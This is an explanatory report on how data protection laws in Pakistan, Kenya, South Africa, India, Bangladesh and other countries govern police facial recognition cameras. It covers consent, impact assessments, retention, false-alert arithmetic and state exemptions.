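The identity register has had a far larger breach. Between 2019 and 2023, according to Saifullah Khan, NADRA reportedly suffered a compromise of personal details belonging to 2.7 million people, a figure he attributes to an official investigation. These details may not have included photographs or fingerprints, so we cannot conclude that 2.7 million face templates were stolen. Even so, a thief with someone's identity number and family details can impersonate that person and can more easily put a name to a leaked picture.

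The victims have few options. DLA Piper finds no duty under the 2016 cybercrime act to report a data breach to the people affected or to any regulator, although some sectors, such as banking, have their own rules. Many of the 2.7 million victims may therefore never learn that they were affected. Those who do can complain to the National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency, which has announced arrests over an alleged trade in call records, SIM details, family registration data and location data. Arrests may deter other sellers, but they cannot recover data already sold.

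In late August 2026, the federal cabinet approved an information security framework for public bodies (Bhutta, 2026, *Information security system okayed*). The framework is meant to lower cybersecurity risks, not to give citizens access to their records.

### A bill that parliament has not passed

The government has been drafting a data protection law since at least 2020. The *Personal Data Protection Act, 2020* (2020), a draft despite its title, would have covered the whole country and normally taken effect a year after promulgation, but it never became law. The Ministry of Information Technology and Telecommunication published a substantially revised draft in 2023, which remains the current bill.

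Under the 2023 bill as written, the Lahore resident would have better answers to all four of her questions than under existing law. She could ask a controller, a term that expressly includes the government, whether it held her data, and could have the data corrected or erased. If the controller refused, she could complain to a new National Commission for Personal Data Protection. A controller would have to report a breach that posed a risk to the commission within 72 hours, and the commission could impose fines of up to US$2 million for unlawful processing. But the draft has no procedure for group claims, so the victims of a breach like NADRA's would have to complain individually.

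The Blavatnik School of Government reads the bill as requiring explicit consent for the use of biometric data, as well as one further ground, such as a function conferred by law. Street cameras cannot meet the consent requirement, so if the bill passed in this form, the police would have to stop using live facial recognition or rely on an exemption. Critics of the earlier draft told Ali that it already gave state institutions many exemptions.

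Progress on the bill has been slow, and accounts of it differ. In March 2026, Chambers described the consultation as complete and the bill as awaiting votes in both houses of parliament. In July, the Blavatnik School of Government reported that the bill was still subject to revision and further consultation. Saifullah Khan wrote on 24 August that most of the drafting was done but political will was missing. By early December there was no sign that parliament had passed the bill.

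The government has issued the Data Governance Policy of 2026, which promises people the right to know which officials have looked at their data and to have it corrected or deleted. Ullah welcomes these ideas but says nobody yet has the legal power to enforce them. The policy leaves compliance to the Pakistan Digital Authority, a federal body created in 2025. Dunya News' *Regulatory authority planned to oversee data governance in federal institutions* (2026) describes the draft as a plan for federal agencies, each of which would appoint a chief data officer. The Punjab Safe Cities Authority is a provincial body, so the policy probably does not apply to the Lahore cameras.

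Pressure to pass the bill may come from exporters sooner than from the public. Pakistan sells about US$4.5 billion of IT services abroad each year and wants to reach US$25 billion within five years. Saifullah Khan argues that foreign banks, hospitals and technology companies will hesitate to send personal data to a country without a data protection law. This gives the government a strong commercial reason to act, but those clients care mainly about how Pakistani companies treat their data, so Parliament could satisfy many of them with a law that barely restricts the police.

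## What a data protection law requires of a city camera system

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 sets out the legal duties that a police force must meet to use facial recognition on the country's streets, most of them before any camera starts operating. The Act's General Regulations add deadlines and detail. The Act's exemptions may release the police from some of these duties, but a controller that cannot claim an exemption must meet all of them.

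A data controller above certain thresholds must first register with Kenya's Data Protection Commissioner, stating what data it will use, about whom and for what purpose, and describing the risks and safeguards. The Data Protection Act, as published by Kenya Law, allows anyone to inspect the register, so a resident could learn from it that a camera system exists.

### Lawful basis and consent

Under section 30, a public authority may process personal data when this is necessary for any task it carries out. Processing without a lawful basis is an offence. Under the regulations, also published by Kenya Law, a controller may rely on only one basis at a time, and must choose it beforehand and be able to demonstrate it at any time. To comply, the police could write a short document that names the statute behind their task and explains why the task needs face-matching and not just ordinary cameras.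 This duty rules out very little because almost everything the police do is a task of a public authority, so any restraint comes from the requirement that the processing be "necessary".

The regulations show why street cameras cannot rely on consent instead. Consent is not free if the controller infers it from a failure to object, or if people cannot refuse without suffering for it. A sign saying that anyone who enters a square agrees to face-matching would fail on both counts, because it treats a failure to object as consent and some people have to cross the square to get to work.

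Two provisions nevertheless require consent. Regulation 6, which lists surveillance cameras and facial recognition among the indirect ways of collecting data, limits controllers to data that the person "has permitted" them to collect. Section 33 of the Act forbids anyone to process a child's data without a parent's or guardian's consent, and makes no exception for public bodies. Read literally, these provisions would rule out nearly every public camera, since street cameras routinely record children. A court would probably look for a narrower reading, because section 28 expressly allows indirect collection that is necessary to prevent or investigate crime.

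In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court of Kenya held that people's consent to biometric collection by the Worldcoin project was neither free nor informed. Operators in Kenya scanned people's irises and faces with a device called the Orb, and the project gave them a digital identity and cryptocurrency in return. The claimants valued this reward at about 7,000 shillings, or US$50. People may have felt that they had to agree in order to get the cryptocurrency, the companies' explanations were vague, and Orb operators often accepted the terms on users' behalf.

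The court also ruled against the companies on grounds other than consent. They had collected data without valid registration or a proper impact assessment, and had given no evidence of the safeguards that the Act requires before data leaves Kenya. They had also carried on after the Commissioner directed them in June 2022 to restrict their processing. The court barred further collection without an adequate assessment or with consent induced by cryptocurrency, and ordered the companies to erase the biometric data within seven days under the Commissioner's supervision. According to RegTech Africa, the regulator later said that the company's systems no longer held any of the 2023 iris scans. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional litigation group that brought the case with four other organisations, credited the regulator with ensuring full compliance.

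The ruling alone would not stop a police camera system, because the police would rely on their public task rather than consent as their lawful basis. The parts of the judgment on registration and impact assessment matter more for cities, because those duties apply whichever basis is used.

The case also shows that controllers and processors can be hard to tell apart when several companies share a project. CIPIT, the Strathmore University centre, describes the two Tools for Humanity companies as processors working for Worldcoin, but the claimants said the two had registered only as controllers. The court held all five companies responsible, which suggests that a city's suppliers could not escape liability by blaming one another.

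### A fixed purpose

The controller must collect data for "explicit, specified and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. "Public safety" is too vague to meet this standard. "Finding people for whom a court has issued an arrest warrant, at these twelve junctions" would be much better. If the police later wanted to identify demonstrators at the same junctions, they would have to show that the new purpose was compatible with the original one. Otherwise, the regulations require fresh consent, which the police could not get from a crowd.

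Read strictly, the rule forbids such a change. An authority can get around it by stating a broad purpose at the start, so the rule's effect depends largely on whether the regulator rejects vague wording. *Comparative view on the use of facial recognition technology by law enforcement*, a South African law article, uses the term "function creep" for the spread of surveillance beyond its original purpose, often without public awareness or regulatory oversight. Its examples include the camera network of Vumacam, a private company.

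The rule also covers the photographs that camera images are compared with. Punjab's police use their Face Trace tool to search driving-licence photographs. A Kenyan force that did the same would have to justify using a photograph taken for a driving licence to identify a suspect.

Kenya's regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), has applied these principles to smaller systems. Its draft guidance for private security firms would stop employers from using security cameras to monitor attendance or performance, and would require a case-by-case justification for any use beyond the stated purpose, according to Vellum's *ODPC's Draft Guidance Note for Private Security*. In October 2025 the ODPC decided a complaint from two people whose neighbours' cameras overlooked their home. MZIZI Africa, which summarises such decisions, reports that the regulator found the recording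 unlawful and awarded 200,000 shillings in compensation. (The outcome field on the same page reads "No Violation", but this looks like a labelling mistake, since the regulator also issued an enforcement notice.)

A police camera on a tall pole can overlook far more homes than a neighbour's camera can. The police could comply by masking windows and courtyards in the image, so that the system captures only what it needs. Mondaq's *Your CCTV's gaze must end at the boundary* discusses the decision for readers in Nigeria, where the government borrowed US$460 million for cameras in Abuja.

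### Special rules for biometric data

A controller needs more than an ordinary lawful basis to use a face template, because the Act classes biometric data as sensitive and section 45 lists the situations in which a controller may use such data. These include legal claims, protecting the life of someone who cannot consent, and data that the person has manifestly made public, but not policing. The police could argue that they need templates for "carrying out the obligations" of the controller, which is also on the list. They could also argue that anyone who walks down a street has made her face public, but this is weaker, since she has shown people her face and not a template. The ODPC's *Guidance Note on Biometric Data* (2025) gives controllers a compliance checklist, but it cannot supply a legal ground that parliament left out. A police force would therefore be safer with a statute that expressly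 authorises face-matching and sets its limits.

South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) classes biometric information as "special personal information", which nobody may process unless an authorisation in the act applies, as the law firm Werksmans explains. Section 27 contains the general authorisations. The police therefore have to identify their legal ground before they buy anything.

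In September 2026, the Information Regulator said that POPIA prohibits by default the use of facial recognition proposed in a police camera tender (van Rooyen, 2026, *Saps bodycam tender collides with Popia's biometrics rules*). The State Information Technology Agency, which buys technology for the government, had advertised for a company to supply and maintain body-worn and dashboard cameras for the national police (Guest, 2026, *Top ICT tenders*). *SAPS wants to deploy AI bodycams with facial recognition* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported on 10 September, five days before the regulator's statement, that the tender also called for facial recognition on the body-worn cameras, although it set no quantities and no law governed the technology's use. *South Africa seeks facial recognition for police body, dashboard cameras* (Burt, 2026) describes the software as integrated with both kinds of camera.

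The prohibition applies only by default. Besides the general authorisations, POPIA's section 33 lifts it for bodies that the law charges with applying criminal law, so the police could readily argue that they are exempt. The regulator's statement was an interpretation of the act, not a court ruling, and could not by itself cancel the tender. But it was well timed, because the police had not yet chosen a supplier and could still remove the feature at little cost.

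Procurement problems have so far delayed the cameras more than privacy law has. Briefly's *SAPS Body-Worn Camera Rollout Stalled as SITA Forced to Re-advertise Bid* reports that the police failed to get approval to deviate from normal procurement, so SITA had to restart the bidding. The acting police minister, Firoz Cachalia, could not give parliament a date for the rollout. The September tender is probably the restarted bid.

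### The impact assessment

The duty to write an impact assessment suits street cameras better than the consent rules do, because it applies to the whole system and does not depend on passers-by knowing about it. A good assessment would cover where the cameras will stand, whose pictures will be on the watch list and how many false alerts the police expect. It would also compare the system with less intrusive options, such as cameras without face-matching.

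If the assessment indicates a high risk, the controller must consult the Commissioner before starting. The table of contents in the regulator's copy of the regulations also lists audits of compliance with the assessment, so the regulator can later check whether the police have done what they promised. The ODPC's draft *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) would require assessments for facial recognition, as well as for loan scoring and content recommendation, according to PPC Land's *Kenya forces impact assessments on recommendation engines and 7 other AI uses*. The draft applies the Act to seven stages of an AI system's life, from defining the problem to deleting the model.

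The duty is weak because the police assess their own system and section 31 does not require them to publish the assessment. They must consult the Commissioner, but the section does not require the Commissioner's approval. Soon after the Act passed, World Privacy Forum's *Expert Commentary* compared these assessments to the environmental ones now routine for construction projects, but doubted that enough people in Kenya had the skills to write them.

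Huduma Namba, a national identity scheme, became the main test of the duty to make an impact assessment. In early 2019 the government collected personal and biometric data across the country for the scheme's database. The Data Protection Act took effect that November, after the collection had ended. In January 2020 the High Court ruled that the government should not process the data until the Act was operating and a regulatory framework was in place. The government announced the rollout of Huduma identity cards on 18 November 2020 without first making an impact assessment. The Katiba Institute and the legal scholar Yash Pal Ghai then brought a separate case against the rollout.

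In *Republic v Mucheru* (2021), a case in the High Court of Kenya, the government argued that it could not have breached a duty that did not exist when it collected the data. The Data Commissioner, whose office had only recently begun work, agreed. Justice Jairus Ngaah disagreed, reasoning that the right to privacy came from the 2010 constitution and that the Act only gave effect to it. The state had therefore always had to protect that right, and section 31 could apply to data collected before the Act took effect. He wrote that the state had chosen "to put the cart before the horse" and had to live with the consequences. He quashed the rollout decision and ordered the government to complete an assessment before processing the data and issuing the cards.

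The government could have written an impact assessment and carried on with the identity scheme, Huduma Namba, since the court did not rule it disproportionate or order the data deleted. That is why Future of Privacy Forum's *How the Kenyan High Court (temporarily) struck down the national digital ID* includes the word "temporarily" in its title. But the ruling marked the beginning of the end for Huduma Namba, according to a news report carried in University of Copenhagen's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*. The same court later ordered a pause in the successor scheme, Maisha Namba, again over a missing impact assessment. Even after losing once on this point, the government apparently still did not treat the assessment as a normal part of planning.

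The reasoning in the Huduma case could prevent camera operators in Nairobi and elsewhere from defending themselves simply by saying they installed their cameras before the 2019 Act. It could also persuade judges in countries like Pakistan, which already have cameras but may not pass a data protection law until later, though a Kenyan ruling doesn't bind them.

Under the judgment, someone who objects to a police camera may get to court faster through a campaign group than alone. The judge rejected Ghai's part of the case because Ghai's own data was at issue and he should have complained to the Commissioner first. The Katiba Institute could go straight to court because an organisation has no personal data and the complaints procedure is only for people who do. Justice Aburili followed the same approach in the Worldcoin case.

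### Telling the public

Before collecting data, a controller must tell people, as far as practicable, what it will collect them for, who else will receive the data and what rights they have. On a street, this means putting signs at the edge of the camera zone with the operator's name, a notice that the software recognises faces, and a telephone number and web page for more details. A sign that mentions only "CCTV" would not tell people about the face-matching. Signs also do little for people who cannot read them or cannot take a route that avoids the cameras.

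The regulations also require a controller that collects data indirectly, for instance with a surveillance camera, to inform the person within fourteen days. This duty is very poorly suited to cameras because the police do not know who most passers-by are. To notify each of them, the police would have to identify everyone, which is much more intrusive than leaving them anonymous. A sensible regulator would accept signs for the general public and require individual notice for people the police stop because of an alert.

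### Deleting the data

Kenyan law does not set a number of days for keeping footage. Controllers may keep data only as long as is reasonably necessary for their purpose, and they must write a retention schedule with time limits and regular audits. The regulations separately require time limits for reviewing data that controllers hold for law enforcement. But the Act allows longer storage when another law authorises it or when it is "reasonably necessary for a lawful purpose", a phrase that a police force could interpret very broadly.

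A reasonable retention schedule would set different periods for different records. Suppose cameras scan 500,000 faces a day and the software raises about 600 alerts. If the police keep every face template for thirty days, they will hold 15 million at any time, compared with about 18,000 records if they immediately delete templates that match nobody and keep only the alerts. The system would find the same people on the watch list either way. Immediate deletion would only prevent the police from searching past scans for someone who was not yet a suspect, so they would have to justify keeping the other templates by the value of such searches.

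Early deletion can destroy evidence, as it did for Nasira Ashfaq in Lahore. The Kenyan Act partly addresses this. If someone asks for erasure but the data is needed as evidence, the controller must keep it, restrict its use and tell the person.

### Access and correction

A Kenyan can ask a controller whether it holds her data and get a free copy within seven days. If a record is wrong, the controller has fourteen days to correct it and must give written reasons if it refuses. It must also take reasonable steps to inform other bodies it has shared the data with. This helps in a linked system, where one agency may correct a false alert while others keep uncorrected copies.

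Requests for camera footage are hard to answer because the police must first find the person in the video. If a woman asks for "all footage of me", they must either watch thousands of hours of video or run her face through facial recognition software, which creates new biometric data about her. She can make the search easier by giving a place and a time.

The right to erasure is weaker than the right to correction because it does not apply when a controller needs the data for a public-interest task or to exercise official authority. People can also object to the processing, but the controller may override the objection by showing a compelling interest, which the police will usually claim to have.

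### Automated decisions

Section 35 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent, and laws that authorise such decisions with suitable safeguards. A controller that makes an automated decision must notify the person in writing, and the person can demand a new decision that does not rest on the software alone.

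A rule on "solely" automated decisions works reasonably well for traffic fines. If a number-plate reader issues a fine with no human involvement, the driver gets a letter and can ask an official to look at the picture. The rule works poorly for facial recognition, because an officer normally decides whether to stop someone after an alert. That decision is not "solely" automated, even if the officer just glanced at the screen and followed the alert. A stronger rule would require the officer to compare the pictures, record the reasons and have the authority to ignore the alert.

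### A day of alerts

An example with assumed numbers shows why that check matters. Cameras scan 500,000 faces in a day, and 100 of them belong to people on the watch list. The software catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore produces 90 true alerts and about 500 false ones, and misses ten people on the list. Only 90 of the roughly 590 alerts, or about 15%, are correct.

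A supplier could truthfully advertise this system as 99.9% accurate, since it handles 499,490 of the 500,000 faces correctly. The figure sounds impressive because nearly everyone in the crowd is not on the list and the software rightly ignores nearly all of them. Police officers need to know a different figure, the chance that an alert is right:

share of correct alerts = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

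Here s is the share of listed people whom the software catches, f is the share of other people whom it wrongly matches, and p is the share of passers-by who are on the list. When p is very small, even a low f swamps the true matches. The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | True alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| Only 10 listed people pass by | 9 | 500 | 2% |
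| False matches fall to 1 in 6,000 people | 90 | 83 | 52% |
| Stricter threshold: catches 80%, wrongly matches 0.01% | 80 | 50 | 62% |

The worst false alert rate that the British government reports for its own police software is one in 6,000. In the last row, a stricter threshold spares 450 innocent people a false alert each day but misses ten more people on the list. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the list contains murderers or people with unpaid fines, so the police need a defined purpose to choose a threshold sensibly.

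The impact assessment is the best chance to find the problem, because the police must judge necessity and proportionality before they start. An assessment that gave only the supplier's 99.9% figure would be inadequate, and the Commissioner could ask for the expected number of false alerts. After a trial, an audit could compare that estimate with the actual number.

Human review can correct many of the errors. Spending two minutes on each of the 590 daily alerts takes about twenty hours of staff time. If staff reject 95% of the false alerts and keep every true one, 25 false alerts and 90 true ones remain, so 78% of the alerts that reach officers are correct. If staff approve whatever the software suggests, officers may stop 500 innocent people a day. The automated-decision clause does not clearly distinguish between careful review and automatic approval.

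The other duties help after a false alert has occurred. A false alert is inaccurate personal data, so the controller must take reasonable steps to correct or erase it without delay, and the retention schedule should ensure that no copy survives. The person can also demand a correction, but only if she finds out about the alert. Correction changes the record but not the software, so a man who resembles a suspect and walks past the same camera every morning may trigger a new alert the day after the police delete the old one. To stop the repeat alerts, he needs the police to remove or replace the suspect's picture or raise the match threshold, and the right to correct his own data doesn't clearly entitle him to either.

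### What the law leaves out

None of the duties above sets a minimum accuracy for the software. The Act's accuracy principle applies to the data a controller holds about people, so it prohibits keeping a false alert but does not limit how many the software may produce. The Act's rules on impact assessments do not require an independent test before purchase or regular publication of error counts, but a city could require both in its contract with the supplier.

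The Act does not expressly require bias testing either. If the 0.1% in the example is an average over two groups of equal size, with a rate of 0.15% in one and 0.05% in the other, the first group would suffer about 375 of the 500 daily false alerts and the second about 125. Nobody would notice the difference without testing the groups separately, because the overall rate would still be 0.1%. The Act's fairness requirement and its duty to assess risks give the Commissioner grounds to insist on such a test. A specific rule would be more reliable, particularly for software trained and tested mainly on faces from other parts of the world.

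Data protection laws rarely ban a particular use outright. A police force with a statutory task, a completed assessment, clear signs and a deletion schedule could argue that it may scan the crowd at a political rally. POPIA comes closest, but its authorisations can lift the prohibition. Only a more specific statute could settle which crimes justify a search, who must approve the watch list and whether police may scan people at rallies and places of worship.

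Cities can fill some of the gaps. Johannesburg's camera by-laws prohibit unauthorised drone cameras and provide for the registration of private cameras, according to Fasken's *Beware POPIA is still there* (2025). Owners need the city's approval for cameras that view public space. These rules do not cover the facial recognition that the national police want to buy, but the city would at least know which private cameras the police might one day connect to that technology.

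## Exemptions for police and security agencies

Most data protection laws include an exemption for the state, so even a law with every duty in Kenya's Data Protection Act may not cover a police control room. Some laws exclude police data altogether. Others lift particular duties when an agency needs this for a purpose such as investigating crime, and some of these also require the exemption to be proportionate. Others let ministers exempt any agency they choose. Many laws combine these approaches.

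### Police data outside the law

Egypt's Personal Data Protection Law of 2020 does not apply to personal data held by "national security authorities", a term it defines to include the Interior Ministry, which runs the police. The exemption applies whatever the authorities need the data for, so a Cairo resident cannot use this law to make the police correct a false alert, even in a minor theft case. A shopping centre with face-matching cameras must obey the law, but the law does not protect copies of its images that the police hold.

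Kenya's Act has a narrower exemption on paper, but its regulations may widen it. Section 51 exempts processing that is "necessary for national security or public interest", but the principles on lawful processing, minimal collection, data quality and security still apply. The word "necessary" suggests that the police have to justify each use. However, the General Regulations treat whatever a national security organ does with personal data under its mandate as processing for national security, and Article 239 of the constitution makes the National Police Service one of those organs. Read literally, these provisions make even the search for a stolen car a national security matter, so the police can skip the impact assessment and the public notices. A court might refuse to let regulations deprive the word "necessary" of its effect in an act of parliament. If it accepted the literal reading,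 a Nairobi resident's best argument against a false alert would be the principle of data quality.

### Duties lifted for particular purposes

Section 3 of Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 exempts a "competent authority" from most of a controller's duties, including the impact assessment and the special rules on sensitive data, when it prevents, investigates or prosecutes crime. The authority must still follow the basic principles, have a lawful basis and report breaches, and the exemption is subject to constitutional rights. On a literal reading, residents also keep their rights of access and correction, because these are in a different part of the Act. But section 3 sets a test of necessity only for national security, so in ordinary policing the police do not have to show that writing an impact assessment would harm an investigation.

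Uganda's Data Protection and Privacy Act of 2019 has a narrower exception. Section 7 allows the collection and use of data without consent when necessary for national security or to prevent, detect, investigate or punish an offence. The police must still keep data accurate and secure. Operators of street cameras cannot get consent from everyone they film, so any country that permits these cameras needs some exception of this kind.

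### Agencies exempted by order

Section 17(2) of India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets the central government, by notification, exempt any "instrumentality of the State" from the Act in the interests of security, public order and some related aims. A notified agency has no duties under the Act, not even to secure its database. The section does not require the government to show that the exemption is necessary or proportionate, to consult a judge or regulator, or to set an end date.

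Indian police often won't need such an order. Section 17(1) exempts data processing from most of the Act if it is done to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence, though the duty of reasonable security still applies. Under the timetable the government announced in November 2025, these provisions start in May 2027, together with most of the duties they lift. A resident could still challenge a notification under the constitution, because the Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in the *Puttaswamy* case of 2017 and requires intrusions to be proportionate. But she would have to go to court, as in Pakistan, rather than complain to the data protection board.

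Britain also gives ministers a role, but with more conditions. ICO's *Exemptions*, guidance from the country's data protection authority, describes the national security exemption as "not a blanket exemption". An agency should be able to show, case by case, that complying would create a real possibility of harm to national security. A minister can settle the question by signing a certificate, which counts as "conclusive evidence" that the exemption is needed, according to UK Parliament's *Data Protection Bill*, a report on the legislation. The regulator must then publish information about the certificate's existence, as ICO's *National security certificates* explains, so people can find out that a minister has signed one.

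### Necessity, proportionality and six African laws

Md Toriqul Islam, who teaches law at Independent University, Bangladesh, told Dhaka Law Review that under international human rights law any restriction on privacy must pass tests of legality, necessity and proportionality. If police want to search a city's stored footage for a kidnapper's face, legality requires a published law that clearly allows such searches. Necessity requires that no less intrusive method would work. The search fails this test if a witness can identify the man, or if officers can find him by watching twenty minutes of video. Proportionality requires that the aim justify the intrusion, even when no gentler method exists. Searching footage from the cameras around a bus station for the two hours after the kidnapping could pass. Keeping a year of everybody's movements in case of a kidnapping is much harder to defend,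 although it might help to solve one.

*Surveillance Law in Africa* (Roberts, Mohamed Ali and colleagues, 2021) compares the laws of Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Sudan with nine principles that include these tests. The principles come from a 2013 declaration with more than 600 civil society signatories, a 2018 UN expert draft and the African Commission's 2019 declaration on freedom of expression. The last column below applies each principle to the kidnapping example.

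| Principle | What the law should provide | The kidnapping search |
|---|---|---|
| Competent judicial authority | A judge who understands technology and human rights approves surveillance in advance | Police apply before searching the archive |
| Legality | Only named agencies may act, within set limits; other surveillance is a crime | The statute covers face searches by this police unit |
| Legitimate aim | A short, precise list, such as terrorism or crimes with sentences of ten years or more | Kidnapping may qualify; an unpaid fine does not |
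| Reasonable grounds | A serious threat and a high chance of finding useful evidence | The suspect was probably near these cameras |
| Necessity | No less intrusive method would work | Witnesses and ordinary viewing have failed |
| Proportionality | Limited scope and duration | One face, a few cameras, two hours |
| Notification | The person learns of the surveillance as soon as this is safe | Police tell the suspect after the arrest |
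| Transparency | Annual figures on requests, grounds and approvals | The search appears in the yearly count |
| Independent oversight | A body outside the police, judiciary and government checks the practice | Inspectors can read the application and the judge's order |

The researchers answered the same 12 questions for each country between April and August 2021. They used only statutes and published sources because of the pandemic and a limited budget. They originally planned to compare African laws with those of Europe, Britain and the United States, but concluded that British and American surveillance law was too flawed to serve as a model.

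A study of six countries found that the state had violated privacy rights in all of them, and found no prosecution of any state employee for illegal surveillance. The laws differed widely. South Africa's interception law contained most of the protections, and its Constitutional Court had suspended parts of it so that parliament would add more. Sudan's national security law let agencies override the protections in other statutes. Egyptian law did not require a court's approval, a necessity test or notice to the person under surveillance, and its definition of national security extended to "anything related to the affairs of the Presidency". Almost any request could fall under such a definition, which would leave a judge very little to weigh in a proportionality test.

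The review is a better guide to wiretapping than to street cameras. Its definition of surveillance includes tracking people's movements, but its principles assume that an agency asks to watch a particular person or place. Live facial recognition scans everyone who walks past, so a judge could approve the watch list but could hardly find reasonable grounds for scanning each passer-by. Some of the law has also changed. Egypt ended its state of emergency in October 2021, the month the review was published, and Nigeria's Data Protection Act came two years later. A desk study can also miss unreported prosecutions, although finding none in six countries still suggests that officials run little risk of being prosecuted.

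### The case for exempting the police

Notifying a suspect can undermine a police investigation. If the police had to inform him within fourteen days of filming him, as Kenya's regulations require for indirect collection, he could destroy evidence or flee. An access request could tip him off in the same way. Mutuma (2025) argues more broadly in *Protecting human rights amid the rise of artificial intelligence surveillance in Africa* that surveillance deserves support when it serves a legitimate obligation, because developing economies can grow only in a safe environment and many African states face terrorism and civil conflict. Mutuma counts at least 14 African states with smart policing or safe city projects and concludes that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, provided governments address the concerns sufficiently.

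The need for secrecy justifies delaying notices and refusing some access requests, but not exempting the police from duties to secure their files and keep data accurate. A leaked watch list would warn suspects more effectively than any access request, and inaccurate data does not help an investigation. Secrecy is therefore a much better argument for exceptions to particular duties, as in Uganda, than for Egypt's exclusion or an Indian notification. Intelligence agencies can object that even a refusal may reveal that they hold a file, because an agency that holds nothing would normally say so. They can avoid this by telling everyone that they neither confirm nor deny holding a file, while an inspector checks any file in private.

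Governments sometimes point out that European law also treats policing separately. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) excludes police work on crime, but the EU adopted a second statute for it in 2016, the Law Enforcement Directive. Under the directive, police may process biometric data only when strictly necessary, must log who consults their databases, and must accept supervision by an independent authority. Neither statute covers national security, so Europe also has a gap, but ordinary police cameras fall under one or the other. A country that copies the GDPR's exclusion without the second statute leaves out the European rules for police work on crime.

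Kenya, Nigeria, Uganda, India, Egypt and Bangladesh all lack a statute of this kind, and full equivalents seem to be very rare in lower-income countries. Senegal instead keeps police files under its general data protection act of 2008, which requires the government to create them by formal regulation after the data protection authority has given its opinion. India does have a separate statute on police biometrics, the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act of 2022, but it mainly widens collection. It allows police to take iris scans as well as fingerprints, and lets a national bureau keep the records for 75 years.

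### Bangladesh's two data laws

An early draft of Bangladesh's law was close to the Egyptian design. According to The Daily Star's *Personal Data Protection Law*, it exempted law enforcement agencies when they carried out "functions of the government". The interim government that took office in 2024 chose a different exemption for its Personal Data Protection Ordinance, which Bangladesh Government Press lists as number 61 of 2025. The ordinance's date is disputed, probably because the government approved it on 9 October, the date that Greenleaf and Al Razi give, and promulgated it on 6 November. Prothom Alo's *Personal data protection ordinance* reported that the government approved the draft on a Thursday, and 9 October was a Thursday.

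Section 24 lets agencies process personal data without consent for national security, defence, public order, crime control, taxation, public health emergencies and the "public interest". Later subsections require agencies to act proportionately and allow the National Data Management Authority, a new enforcement body outside the police, to review how they use the exemption. Islam told Dhaka Law Review that these safeguards would not work in practice. The ordinance does not define "public interest", require a judge's approval or make agencies publish how often they rely on the section. People also have no strong way to challenge an exemption in an independent court.

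The larger problem is that a companion statute, the National Data Management Ordinance, places the reviewer, the Authority, in the Prime Minister's Office. Hossain explains in *New data laws in Bangladesh* that the Authority designs and operates the system that links national identity cards, passports, tax numbers and other registers, and also enforces the rules on using them. It would therefore have to investigate misuse of its own system. Section 49 of the data protection ordinance also lets the government give the Authority binding directions on matters such as sovereignty and foreign relations, and section 54 allows emergency orders without a clear threshold. According to Prothom Alo, government officials or appointees fill all five seats on the selection and review committee in the approved draft.

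Under section 3, the data-management ordinance takes precedence over any other law on collecting, storing, processing and securing personal data. If it required a ministry to share records that the data protection ordinance allowed it to use only for their original purpose, the duty to share would presumably prevail. Lawyers disagree about how much protection the data protection ordinance provides. Hossain finds no general duty on state bodies to limit their purposes or collect as little data as possible. Islam reads sections 5 and 24 as requiring purpose limitation and forbidding disproportionate effects on people's rights. On Islam's reading, a resident could object if the police used tax records to identify demonstrators, but would have to object to the same Authority.

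In DigiBanglaTech's *Clarification and Further Engagement on PDPO and NDGO* (2025), an open letter, the government said it had consulted extensively with stakeholders in Bangladesh and abroad. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on Digital Policy Reforms in Bangladesh*, from an alliance of companies, investors, academics and civil society groups, described the consultations as irregular and poorly communicated. The approved draft included an unusual safeguard under which government employees involved in a violation would face fines and trial before a tribunal. Prothom Alo reported that experts welcomed this provision but asked how anyone would identify the culprit when officials act on orders from above.

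The February 2026 amendment did not change section 24. Digital Policy Alert's *President implemented Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Ordinance, 2026* dates the amendment to 5 February and describes two changes that mattered mainly to businesses: it narrowed the rule on keeping copies of data inside the country and replaced prison terms for company managing directors with fines.

*An Overview of Bangladesh's Personal Data Protection Act, 2026* (Wali and Amjad, 2026) reports that parliament replaced the ordinance in April with the Personal Data Protection Act, Law 63 of 2026. Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb, the former interim official, told DigiBanglaTech that the new government had dropped criminal penalties for large-scale privacy violations, but that people could now take legal action against the government over their data. In the Daily Observer's *Is privacy protected in Bangladesh?* (2026), a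 law student writes that the exemption remains in section 24 of the Act, still covering national security, public order, public interest and crime prevention, and that the Authority still operates under the Prime Minister's Office.

IANS's *Bangladesh's data protection law lacks power to protect citizen data* (2026) quotes The Daily Star's verdict that the enforcement body "cannot fully investigate the government that created it". This fairly describes the Authority's position, but not its formal powers. According to Wali and Amjad, the Authority can enter any premises, inspect equipment and stored data, issue binding instructions and impose fines, which would be enough to examine a police control room. But it has no protection from the people it would be investigating, since its superiors could discourage an inspection or order it stopped. Taiyeb's point about legal action is relevant because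 a judge does not answer to the Prime Minister's Office.

### Can a new law make abuse legal?

Bulelani Jili, whose work on Chinese surveillance technology in Africa covers Nairobi's camera network, warns that new surveillance laws can legalise abuse. The warning is plausible because legality is part of the human rights test, along with necessity and proportionality. If police scan faces without any statute, a resident can object that no law allows it. A vague statute removes that objection, so the resident has to argue that the scanning is unnecessary or disproportionate, which is harder to prove from outside the police.

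Edward Snowden's revelations of 2013 led courts in Britain and the United States to rule against mass surveillance, according to a review by Roberts and colleagues. Both countries then passed laws that were supposed to restrain the agencies. Critics quoted in the review say that the USA Freedom Act extended some forms of mass surveillance and that Britain's Investigatory Powers Act legitimized it. Surveillance powers can also spread beyond their stated purpose. Supporters of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the attacks of September 2001, said it was needed to prevent terrorism, but the overwhelming majority of convictions that relied on its surveillance powers had nothing to do with terrorism.

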